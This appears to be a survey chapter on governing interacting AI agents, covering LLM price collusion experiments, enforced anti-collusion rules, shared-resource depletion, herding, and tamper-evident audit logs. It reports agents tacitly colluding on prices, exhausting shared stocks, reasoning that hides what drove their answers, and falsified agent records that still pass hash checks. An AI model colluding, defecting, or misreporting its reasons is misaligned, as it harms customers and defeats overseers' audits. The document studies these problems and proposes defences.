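The best-known evidence from a real market predates pricing by language models. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's pricing, such as how often its price changed. Stations without local competitors did not raise their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. The increase was 28% in the 2020 working paper.

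This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition rather than only helping each station estimate demand. But the study infers which stations adopted the software, and it had no access to the programs themselves. German stations have to report every price change to the competition authority, which passes the data on to consumer apps. This gives the authority unusually good data for detecting collusion, but stations can use the same data to sustain it.

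In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, but not the demand formula. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, and they could communicate only through their prices.

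Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two instructions. The first repeated that profit was the goal, and the second told agents that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both, but the first instruction led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. When asked directly, the agents given the first instruction also answered that lower prices sell more, even without being told. A company could therefore cause collusive pricing with an instruction that looks harmless to its own lawyers.

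The agents also wrote plans for the next round, and in some they warned against starting a price war. To test whether these plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the market to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set its price again. The agent chose a substantially higher price. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

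Reading agents' reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard against collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models and found that the one whose explanations best matched how it set prices also kept prices above the competitive level.

### How fragile the collusion is

Agents in these experiments are usually near-identical, whereas real competitors use different models, data and goals. Keppo and colleagues varied these one at a time. Most of their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. With two sellers, the competitive price was about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92. Each row below is an average of ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

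| Sellers | Price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One patient agent, one simpler program that keeps learning by trial and error | $1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
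| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Prices fell when the agents differed in patience, data or type of program, but not when they differed in model size, because the larger model set a stable high price and the smaller one learned to follow it. A market of strong and weak agents can therefore harm customers through high prices, and also through the worse terms that weak agents tend to get when they bargain.

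Keppo and colleagues conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion, but the last three rows exaggerate this effect because they compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under the paper's demand formula, the competitive price falls to about $1.33 for four sellers and $1.31 for five. Compared with these lower prices, four sellers overcharged by about 23%, slightly more than two sellers did. Five sellers never settled on a common price, which suggests weaker coordination, but they still overcharged by about 15%.

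Collusion also held up better with a newer model. Two patient agents using GPT-5-mini charged 57% above $1.47, and still charged 42% above $1.47 when one of them couldn't see its rival's past prices. Each figure comes from only five runs, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

Each of these differences suggests a remedy, but few organisations have the information to apply it. A data vendor knows which competitors buy its price feed and could stop selling it to them, though it would lose revenue. A competition authority trying to preserve a variety of models would need to know which model each seller uses. Each seller knows only its own model, and a model's developer knows its customers but may not know that they compete.

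### Rules that agents read and rules that software enforces

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules can stop agents from dividing a market between them. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they saw the results of up to 30 past rounds and kept notes between rounds.

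The design came from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which each product's price started at $100 and fell by 50 cents for every unit produced, and each unit cost either $40 or $50 to make. Suppose one firm can make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other firm has the opposite costs. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns roughly $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product and limits itself to 60 units, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800.

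Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues looked for two signs of such a division: specialisation, which is how unevenly a firm splits its output between the products, and concentration, which is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. In the example, concentration is 0.54 under competition and 1 when each product has only one maker. The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) after comparing it with the competitive level.

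The agents played under one of three regimes. In the first, they had no rules and simply maximised profit. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might monitor their decisions, but a breach had no consequences. The third regime used a governance graph, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them and the consequences of each move. Software outside the agents enforced it:

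1. **Detect.** Each round, a program without a language model checked the public results for four signs: both firms changing output in the same direction, output that stayed nearly identical across firms, high concentration and high specialisation.
2. **Warn.** If the signs passed fixed thresholds, the firm moved from "active" to "warning", which cost it nothing.
3. **Fine.** If the pattern continued, the firm lost 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then all of it, with a minimum fine of $200.
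4. **Suspend.** Persistent coordination could exclude a firm from the market for several rounds.
5. **Restore.** Two rounds of improvement earned a credit that lowered the fine by one level, and warnings and suspensions expired by themselves.

Each round, every agent received a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover. Apart from suspensions, the software didn't change the quantities the agents chose. It logged every step with the version of the rules in force.

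Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each regime 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the other two:

| Outcome | No rules | Written rules | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the average grade in all six pairings. The written rules had mixed effects, lowering the grade from 3.20 to 2.40 when both agents used Grok-4 Fast but raising it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini.

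The graph is based on the same theory as the repeated game, where the expected penalty must be at least as large as the extra profit from collusion. In practice, the threat of a penalty was rarely enough by itself. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. A marketplace that copied this design should expect to impose penalties often.

The experiment also overstates how much the graph helped customers, because the grades rely on two of the signs that triggered the fines. The notices advised agents to spread their output across both products, which also improved the run's grade. If each firm in the example above made 30 units of each product, concentration would be 0.5 and specialisation zero, so the run would receive the best grade. But the price would be $70, the same as when the firms divided the market, and each firm would earn $1,500,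 more than under competition. The check for nearly identical output might catch this, but the grade wouldn't reflect it. Average prices would have been a better measure of the benefit to customers.

The experiment does not separate the effects of the fines and the notices on the improvement, since the agents with written rules received no feedback. It also had only two firms, which makes coordination relatively easy to detect.

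Keppo and colleagues got the opposite result for written rules. When they told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the price for two patient agents fell to $1.04, barely above the unit cost of $1. So a prompt can work in one market and fail in another, even with what appears to be the same model. The instruction nearly eliminated the sellers' profits, which would give a seller a strong reason to remove it. Keppo and colleagues also consider it impractical at present to check companies' prompts.

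An enforced graph avoids that problem but needs more data. A marketplace can see quantities, prices and market shares, which is enough for the detection step. It can't calculate a fine as a share of profit unless it knows the sellers' costs. A competition authority can demand those figures, but usually only in an investigation that takes months.

### Parallel prices and the law

Competition law mostly targets agreements. In the United States, the Sherman Act's ban on price-fixing requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and the courts have long held that parallel pricing alone does not meet that requirement. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. But in the *Wood Pulp* case of 1993, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if no other explanation is plausible. If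 agents learn by themselves to keep prices high, customers may suffer as much as under a cartel even though the sellers have broken no law.

Authorities have a stronger case when competitors share a tool or confidential data. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used private data from competing landlords. Under the settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may no longer use such data to recommend current rents and may train its models only on data at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell when one agent lost access to its rival's price history, and they see this as support for the approach. The support is partial because their experiment withheld past prices, which may well be public, while the case concerned confidential data.

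Companies also can't expect an authority to accept ignorance as an excuse. In 2026 remarks that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad, a senior official at the Department of Justice, said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." His remark concerns how companies should supervise their pricing tools, and it doesn't make tacit collusion illegal.

Monitoring whole markets could find collusion that agreements and documents don't reveal, but it may also flag lawful pricing. If the price of memory chips rises by 10%, every server supplier may raise its prices within minutes because the suppliers' agents all read the same news. Suppliers that use the same model may also set similar prices simply because the model responds to similar data in similar ways.

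The competitive benchmark is uncertain too. Some studies read high prices combined with one-cent price cuts as a sign of collusion, but Struski and colleagues note that the slow traders in their double auction did the same. Those traders also often made first offers close to the first price they saw, which a monitor could mistake for coordination.

If collusion is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a monitor covers 1,000 product markets, 20 of which are collusive. If it detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it produces 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Automatic fines would then fall mostly on innocent sellers, who might avoid price changes that look like coordination even when their costs have changed.

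An alarm is therefore better used to start an inquiry than to impose a fine. Cost data can help show whether prices rose because of a shared increase in costs or because margins grew, and an authority can check whether prices fell again when costs did. A single buyer sees only its own quotes, and a regulator sees what the law entitles it to collect. The marketplace sees all offers soonest, but it may earn a percentage of every sale and so profit from high prices. Its data is useful to a regulator, but its judgment of whether sellers are colluding may be biased.

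The marketplace can discourage collusion without accusing anyone by showing cheaper sellers more prominently. Undercutting then wins more customers, which raises its payoff above the 18 in the repeated game. If the payoff rose to 24, the threshold for sustaining collusion would increase from 8/14 (about 0.57) to 14/20 (0.7). A false alarm does little damage because lawful parallel pricing isn't punished.

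### Emptying a shared lake

Agents that share a resource face a similar conflict between individual and joint interests, but here restraint usually benefits everyone. In 2024 Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a set of simulations in which five agents share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The agents can talk between catches, and the simulation runs for 12 months.

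If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain, and the lake is full again the next month. If each catches 12 tons, the stock falls from 100 tons to 40 and recovers only to 80. The next catch leaves 20 tons, which double to 40. In the third month the agents try to catch 60 tons and empty the lake. Each agent has then caught at most 32 tons in total, but could have caught 120 over the year by taking 10 a month.

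Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested exhausted the shared resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk and when the prompt had them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. These models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The benefit of conversation still creates a problem for regulators, because agents that say "let's all produce less" may be protecting a lake or forming a cartel, and a monitor can't tell which from the words alone.

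Software can enforce a quota whether or not the agents restrain themselves. Each catch reduces what remains available, like spending recorded on the shared counter. As with discounted servers, the quota has to apply to each principal rather than each agent.

A quota also has to match the state of the resource. Ten tons per agent is sustainable in a full lake, but if disease reduces the stock to 80 tons, the same quota leaves 30 tons, which recover to 60. The next catch leaves 10, which recover to 20, and the lake is empty a month later, even though every agent obeyed the quota. Whoever sets the quota therefore needs regular measurements of the stock and the power to reduce the quota quickly.

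Sanctions help only if someone applies them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested agents in a game where each could contribute to a common fund or keep its money and still benefit from the others' contributions. The agents chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without this option. Some conventional models sustained high contributions, while several models trained for step-by-step reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1, contributed little. The option to punish therefore didn't guarantee cooperation, and more capable reasoning could make it easier for an agent to see the advantage of letting others pay. The governance graph left punishment to software, which had to start with a warning. Elinor Ostrom also found this gradual approach in long-lasting human arrangements for shared resources.

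The operator of the resource usually has the data needed for all three remedies. A marketplace has records of how many delivery slots remain and who booked them, and can stop a buyer that takes too many. But on the open web, each site has data only on its own traffic. If thousands of shopping agents overload a group of small shops that share a payment provider, the provider may be the only party able to measure the full load, and it may have no agreement with the agents' operators that lets it set a quota.

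### When every agent switches supplier

Suppose 1,000 buying agents choose between two suppliers, each of which can fill 600 orders a day. One day the second supplier is $20 cheaper, and within a minute all 1,000 agents order from it. It can't fill 400 of the orders, so its pricing agent raises the price sharply. The first supplier, which has received no orders, cuts its price, and the next day all the agents switch to it. Each agent makes a sensible choice given the information it has, but together they cause shortages at one supplier and idle stock at the other.

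The risk grows if many buyers use the same model, because their agents may respond in the same way to a rumour or a misleading product page. Reid and colleagues also expect open environments to produce failures across whole populations of agents.

A similar collapse, known as the Flash Crash, hit the US stock market on 6 May 2010. According to the official investigation, an investment firm used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program based its selling rate on recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which increased the volume and made the program sell faster. Some shares briefly traded for a cent, and the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points during the day, much of it within minutes, before recovering most of the loss.

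An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange helped stop the fall by giving buyers time to return. The pause came from a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices or orders move too far too fast. In the supplier example, the marketplace could stop accepting a supplier's orders when orders reach three times the usual rate, and show the buyers' agents how much stock remains. The 400 excess buyers would then learn of the shortage before committing to anything.

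A circuit breaker can also move the problem elsewhere. In 2010 many individual shares continued to fall after the futures market had begun to recover, and US regulators later introduced coordinated limits for single shares. If one marketplace pauses orders, agents may rush to another that hasn't. Agents that expect a pause may also order early, which triggers the pause sooner. A hospital that needs a replacement server today can't wait for a pause to end, so a marketplace may need an exemption for urgent orders and some way to prevent every buyer from claiming it.

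Delays are gentler because they spread orders out before a crisis starts. If each agent compares suppliers at a random time of day, about 42 of the 1,000 will do so in any hour. The cheaper supplier can then raise its price gradually as orders arrive, and later buyers will have less reason to switch. The marketplace could also collect orders for ten minutes and process them together, just as it might hold suppliers' bids until a deadline. Under both methods, some buyers wait longer or miss a good offer.

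A company can add a random delay to its own agents without any outside data, but it has little reason to do so alone, since its agents would then arrive after everyone else's. The marketplace can impose the delay on all agents, and it has the order data that a circuit breaker needs. A supplier sees only its own orders, so when they surge it can't tell whether its competitors are losing customers or the whole market is growing. Where agents buy directly from suppliers' websites, nobody can see or pause all the orders.

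## Records that let an outsider reconstruct an interaction

Even a single order can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. Suppose the buyer refuses to pay for the 12 servers because its agent had no authority to spend $16,800, and the marketplace's arbitrator asks both companies for their records. The arbitrator has to answer five questions:

| Question | Evidence | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The signature on the acceptance | Several running copies of the agent share one key |
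| Under whose authority? | The mandate and the history of the spending limit | The supplier never saw the limit change |
| On what information? | The messages, web pages and tool results that the agent read | The buyer kept a summary but not the originals |
| What did the agents agree? | The last offer, the acceptance and the terms | Each company has a different "last offer" |
| When did each step happen? | The times in both companies' logs | The companies' clocks disagree |

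Two companies can keep thorough logs and still leave these questions open. The buyer's purchasing system might record the negotiation as "request 7731", while its agent platform uses a session number and the supplier uses "order 58-204". If the agent bought from this supplier four times that afternoon, the arbitrator has to match the entries by amount and time, and two orders for the same amount may be impossible to tell apart. If the logs show that the buyer lowered the limit four seconds before the acceptance, but the two systems' clocks may differ by ten seconds, the arbitrator also can't tell which came first.

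*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping such trails coherent. On a marketplace, the operator could be the marketplace. When two companies' agents deal with each other directly, there may be no such operator, so the companies have to agree on a joint record.

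### Building a joint record

Reid and colleagues' proposal for signed, connected records leaves the details open. One way to build such a record takes four steps:

1. **Share an identifier.** The first message carries a transaction number, which both companies attach to every related entry in their own systems. Cui (2026), in *Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework for AI Agent Collaboration*, proposed a message format with a field for this number, and a gateway that matches the two companies' trails. The proposal was an individual Internet-Draft and expired in August 2026.
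2. **Sign.** Each company signs the entries about its own agent's actions, including the transaction number.
3. **Chain the entries.** Each new entry contains the hash of the one before it, which fixes their order without relying on clocks.
4. **Deposit a copy.** The companies regularly send the latest hash to a third party. This one value is enough to detect a change in any earlier entry.

The third party could be the marketplace or a public blockchain. A blockchain avoids dependence on one custodian. However, the survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that storing records there doesn't solve the matching problem. Two companies can each deposit a perfect log of the same interaction but file it under unrelated numbers, so an outsider can't tell that the logs belong together.

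A three-entry record of the server purchase shows how the chain reveals a change. The toy hash used here multiplies the previous entry's hash by ten, adds the new entry's amount, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. For the first entry, the previous hash is set to zero.

| Entry | Signed by | Content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer, Monday | Limit set at $20,000 | 18 | 9 |
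| 2 | Buyer, Wednesday | Limit lowered to $10,000 | 92 | 2 |
| 3 | Supplier, Thursday | Total of $16,800 agreed | 66 | 39 |

After the dispute begins, the buyer changes entry 1 to $10,000 to make it seem that the agent never had a higher limit. The arbitrator recalculates the hash of entry 1 and gets 9, but entry 2 contains 18. The buyer could hide the mismatch by rewriting entry 2 as well, because it signs both entries. But the new entry 2 would have the hash 2, while entry 3 still contains 92, and the buyer can't sign a new entry 3 in the supplier's name.

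If the buyer had written all three entries itself, it could have rebuilt and re-signed the whole chain. Only the marketplace's copy of the final hash would then expose the change, because the original chain ends in 66 and the new one in 39.

A cheat could easily find another entry with the same two-digit hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a feasible way to do this. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test in which the checks caught all 500 attempts to change, delete, reorder or forge entries in ten-entry logs, as the mathematics predicts. But the deletions removed an entry from the middle, and a company that drops the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that still passes the checks. The design also uses the same secret key to make and check the hashes. Anyone able to check the log could therefore forge it, so companies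 that don't trust each other need signatures instead.

### Twenty hashes for a million entries

To check an old entry in a chain, the arbitrator has to work through every later one. This is slow on a busy marketplace, and many of those entries concern other companies. A Merkle tree makes this unnecessary. The log's operator hashes every entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The operator signs the root and the number of entries, which together form a checkpoint.

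Suppose the log has four entries and the supplier wants to prove that entry 3 is among them. It gives the arbitrator entry 3, the hash of entry 4, and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. The arbitrator hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4, combines that with the joint hash, and compares the outcome with the signed root. Each additional hash in the proof doubles the size of the log it can cover, so 20 hashes are enough for a million entries. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes.

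The operator could still show the buyer one root and the supplier another. To make this harder, witnesses can sign each checkpoint, and a further proof can show that a later checkpoint extends an earlier one without changing it. Witnesses help only if they are independent of the operator and compare what different users see.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) combines the signed message, the Merkle proof, the checkpoint and any proof of delegated authority into an evidence bundle for each message. An arbitrator can check a bundle offline, even if one company has shut down its systems. The checking program accepts a bundle only if it passes every check in a policy the companies agreed on beforehand.

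The test used 300 synthetic healthcare cases. In each, a doctor's agent refers a patient, a consultant's agent orders a scan, a laboratory's agent returns the result, and a final message submits an insurance claim. A typical bundle was 4.6 to 6.9 kilobytes. Checking a claim took about 930 milliseconds, or 352 without checking the checkpoint history. The history check was slow because the program read 1,200 saved checkpoints twice and verified two signatures in each every time, for 4,800 verifications in total. A second is negligible in a dispute over one order, but the time would grow with the history.

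The program rejected all 17 bundles with a deliberate defect. In a harder test, Alshammari and Bahsi replaced the laboratory result behind a claim with another genuine result for the same patient and examination. The program accepted the claim in all 100 trials because it checked that the result was genuine, but not that it was the one the claim referred to. After they required each claim to include a signed reference to the exact result, the program rejected all 200 wrong references. A buyer could make the same kind of substitution by presenting last month's approval of a $16,800 order as approval of this one.

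The prototype's witness provides less assurance than the design suggests. It ran in the same process as the log and didn't compare checkpoints, so its independence was only an assumption.

### When a valid log is wrong

A joint log can prove who vouched for which statement and in what order. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets a higher standard for agents. For every action of a chosen kind, it must be impossible to later deny that the action happened or alter its content or position in the sequence. Hashes and signatures alone can't meet this standard, because they protect only what someone recorded in the log.

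*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and its hash chain verifies, but it lists three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao classifies that email as "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it.

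The example also shows that a claim is easier to refute than to confirm. One email without an approval disproves the firm's statement if the list of approvals is complete, but confirming the statement requires evidence that no email is missing. Zhao therefore asks firms to specify in advance which policy and period a claim covers, which records would settle it, and who writes those records.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on software that runs coding agents. They made one program falsify its own record during 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The program's hash chain verified every time, because the program had computed it from the false record.

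Software can also leave events out of its records without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, failed to record some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls at once, for example, the tool rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues also had a language model examine the code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

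Careful reading is a poor substitute for such a record. When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched records. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 85% of the changes but wrongly flagged 42% of the untouched records. A human panel detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

A second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues placed a logger outside the agent software, where it captured all traffic with the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. They compared the two records in both directions to find missing and invented entries. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers added exceptions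 for harmless differences. The method therefore needs adjusting to each log format before anyone relies on it.

Relying on the logger means trusting the company that runs it to be honest, which a supplier has no reason to do. The model's developer can provide an outside check if it keeps its own copies of the exchanges. In this study, those copies matched the logger's in all 708 cases. The counterparty is the obvious second record-keeper for messages between companies, but it can't confirm what happened inside the buyer, such as whether the agent looked up its spending limit again on Thursday.

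### Receipts from the other side

A receipt makes the counterparty's record available to the company whose agent acted. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, describes a system called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs the receipt:

1. The agent's access token contains its owner's public encryption key. The token issuer's signature covers this key, so the agent can't substitute another.
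2. The service checks the token, carries out or refuses the request, and writes a receipt with the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a Merkle log.
4. The owner finds the receipt by the hash of the token, verifies it and decrypts it.

A compromised agent can't forge these receipts because it doesn't have the service's key. Someone who steals that key could backdate a receipt, so Sello checks whether the key was still valid when the log accepted the entry. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, and each receipt was 467 bytes long. Figuera measured this on a laptop with a simulated log, so the timings exclude network delays.

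Sello produces no receipt when an agent acts without calling a participating service. A service can also collude with the agent's operator to sign a false receipt. The log's operator could return only ten of an owner's twenty receipts, and all ten would still verify. Figuera put Sello's adoption at zero in May 2026, and most services gain little by issuing receipts.

A supplier has a reason to sign a receipt for an order, since it wants the sale, but much less reason to sign one for a cancellation that arrives a minute before dispatch. Without that receipt, the buyer could prove that it wrote the cancellation but not that the supplier received it. A marketplace could solve this by relaying all messages and signing a receipt for each delivery.

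The companies also need to agree on what a receipt means. Alshammari and Bahsi define it as the receiver's statement that it has admitted a particular message for processing under a particular version of its policy. A receipt doesn't prove that anyone read the message or acted on it.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds the permission token and the exact policy behind each decision to the receipt. The requesting agent and the service that enforces the policy both sign the receipt. This would help the arbitrator find out which spending limit the buyer's system applied, but if the buyer runs both the agent and the service, the second signature gives an outsider little extra assurance.

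### The agent's own explanation

The Singapore Consensus recommends logging an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how the information it found affected its decisions. Suppose the procurement agent wrote, "The limit is $20,000, so $16,800 is acceptable." A signed log can prove that the model produced this sentence before it accepted the offer, but not that the limit was why it accepted.

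In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how far a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to test questions and, when a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are old, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

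People and models who review a record can also give the agent's words too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked three models to label which of their quotations rested on something other than the agent's own statements. The models overestimated the share that did by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. Adding the outside logger's record barely helped, because much of what the models quoted from it was also the agent's own text.

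The arbitrator can learn more from the agent's inputs and actions. A log entry showing that the agent last looked up its limit on Monday explains the mistake better than a paragraph about prudent spending. If the buyer kept the complete input and the same model version is still available, the arbitrator could also rerun the decision with the corrected limit, much as Fish and colleagues reran a pricing decision with a different plan. Because a model's output is partly random, the arbitrator would need many runs, which would show only how the model tends to behave.

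### What A2A keeps by default

Both companies' agents receive A2A's task and context IDs, which can serve as the shared transaction number if each company copies them into its purchasing and payment systems. A buyer that loses its task IDs can ask the supplier's server for a list of the tasks it is allowed to see, but the list comes from the supplier's own records, which may no longer exist. Ghumare notes that A2A's toolkit keeps tasks in working memory by default, so they disappear when the program restarts unless a developer has connected a database.

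Developers often use tracing to follow a request through several programs. Each program passes on the same trace ID and records when its step started, how long it took and whether it failed. In an example from Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, an agent tries to delete a customer's data. The same trace ID appears at the gateway and in the authorisation check, so an engineer can see where the system refused the request. A2A's toolkit optionally supports OpenTelemetry, a common tracing standard. Ghumare warns that if a request passes from an A2A agent to MCP tools, each layer still produces its own trace.

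A2A's optional Traceability extension can reveal more of the other agent's work. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes a log that lists each call to a tool or another agent, with the called agent's log nested inside the caller's. The basic protocol omits these details, according to the documentation of the agent framework trpc-agent-go. Suppliers may prefer that, because a list of the sales agent's tool calls could show the buyer that the agent had just looked up the lowest acceptable price.

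Kang and Diponegoro found that the extension helps to match records but doesn't make them tamper-evident or let anyone replay a decision, so it isn't an audit log. A separate tracing extension from Aion doesn't require the receiving server to return the trace ID, so the buyer may not know whether the supplier kept it. Aion also warns developers to treat custom tags as untrusted, because an attacker could use them to insert false lines into a log.

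Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, including some agents, to be able to record events automatically. The requirement applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. An agent that buys servers probably doesn't count as high-risk. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Confidentiality

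A complete record would help the arbitrator but could hurt both companies. It may contain the buyer's spending limit, the supplier's costs, personal data and details of access tokens. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore describes such logs as a high-value target. If the marketplace stores the logs, it also learns how each member bargains and could use that knowledge to favour other members or its own products.

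The joint log can store hashes in place of sensitive content. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design for agents that work across organisations, in which the receiving organisation logs the agent, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's inputs. In a dispute, a company hands over the original inputs and the arbitrator checks their hash against the one in the log. The supplier in the three-entry example would likewise need only the hash of entry 2 to write its own entry.

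A plain hash doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess. If the supplier assumes the limit is a whole number of dollars below $100,000, it can hash every possibility in less than a second and see which one matches. So the buyer has to add a random value before hashing, as with the selectively disclosed credentials described earlier. The buyer also has to keep the original, because without it the hash proves only that something existed. The marketplace's terms could therefore require members to keep originals and let the arbitrator draw conclusions from missing ones.

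Encryption keeps the content available without showing it to the log's operator. In Sello, however, only the owner can decrypt a receipt, so the evidence is lost if the owner loses the key, and the owner can refuse to produce evidence that is unfavourable. A marketplace could require a second encrypted copy for the arbitrator and split that copy's key between two organisations so that neither could read it alone. Even with encryption, Sello's public log shows which service signed each receipt, so a competitor could count a supplier's receipts to estimate its sales.

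If the companies hash each field separately, the buyer can reveal the limit that applied on Thursday without revealing its bargaining instructions. The buyer might disclose only the fields that support its case, but the arbitrator can see from the chain how many entries and fields exist and ask for the rest.

The joint record also needs its own access rules. Zhao recommends that a second record-keeper store only the fields needed to check a claim and limit who can read them and for how long. Companies can keep personal data outside the log and, when asked to delete it, erase it together with the random value, which leaves a hash that nobody can interpret. But if the buyer deletes its originals after 30 days and the supplier has a year to bring a claim, most of the log will be unreadable when the arbitrator needs it.

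## Who makes and enforces the shared rules

An arbitrator with a complete record of the server purchase still needs rules to judge it by and someone to enforce the decision. Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models, because they expected programs from different companies to deal with one another. Two of their designs, law-governed interaction and electronic institutions, remain useful models for institutions that govern agents.

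### A controller beside every agent

Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, started from systems whose parts come from different organisations that know little about each other. Since nobody can inspect all the parts, their design regulates only the messages. Each agent sends and receives everything through a controller, a small trusted program, and all the controllers apply the same written law. An order on the marketplace would work like this:

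1. The procurement agent sends a structured acceptance for 12 servers at $1,400 each.
2. Its controller looks up what the law prescribes for such a message, given the agent's current state. The state might include a remaining budget of $10,000.
3. The controller carries out the law's ruling, which can be to forward the message, block it, change it or update the agent's state. Here it blocks the order, because $16,800 exceeds the budget.
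4. If the order had passed, the supplier's controller would have confirmed that it came from a controller under the same law, then applied the law again before delivering it.

The law can also set deadlines. If the buyer hasn't paid after 30 days, its controller can stop forwarding new orders.

Each controller decides based on its own agent's state, so the system needs no central server and can grow easily. But when several sub-agents share a limit, they still need either a common counter or a portion of the limit assigned to each in advance.

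*Decentralized Regulation of Distributed Systems* (Minsky, 2007) describes a working implementation of the design, called Moses, whose rules can depend on what an agent did earlier. *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks* (Minsky, 2014) extends the idea to whole systems and stresses that the controllers need no knowledge of the components' code. This suits agents built on language models, since a model's code reveals little about what it will do.

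### Roles and scenes

Electronic institutions, which Marc Esteva, Carles Sierra and colleagues developed in Barcelona, regulate agents' dealings from start to finish. An early model was a Spanish fish market, where buyers register, bid in the auction hall and then settle their bills. An electronic institution divides business into scenes, each with its own rules of conversation. Each agent's role determines which scenes it may enter and what kinds of message it may send there.

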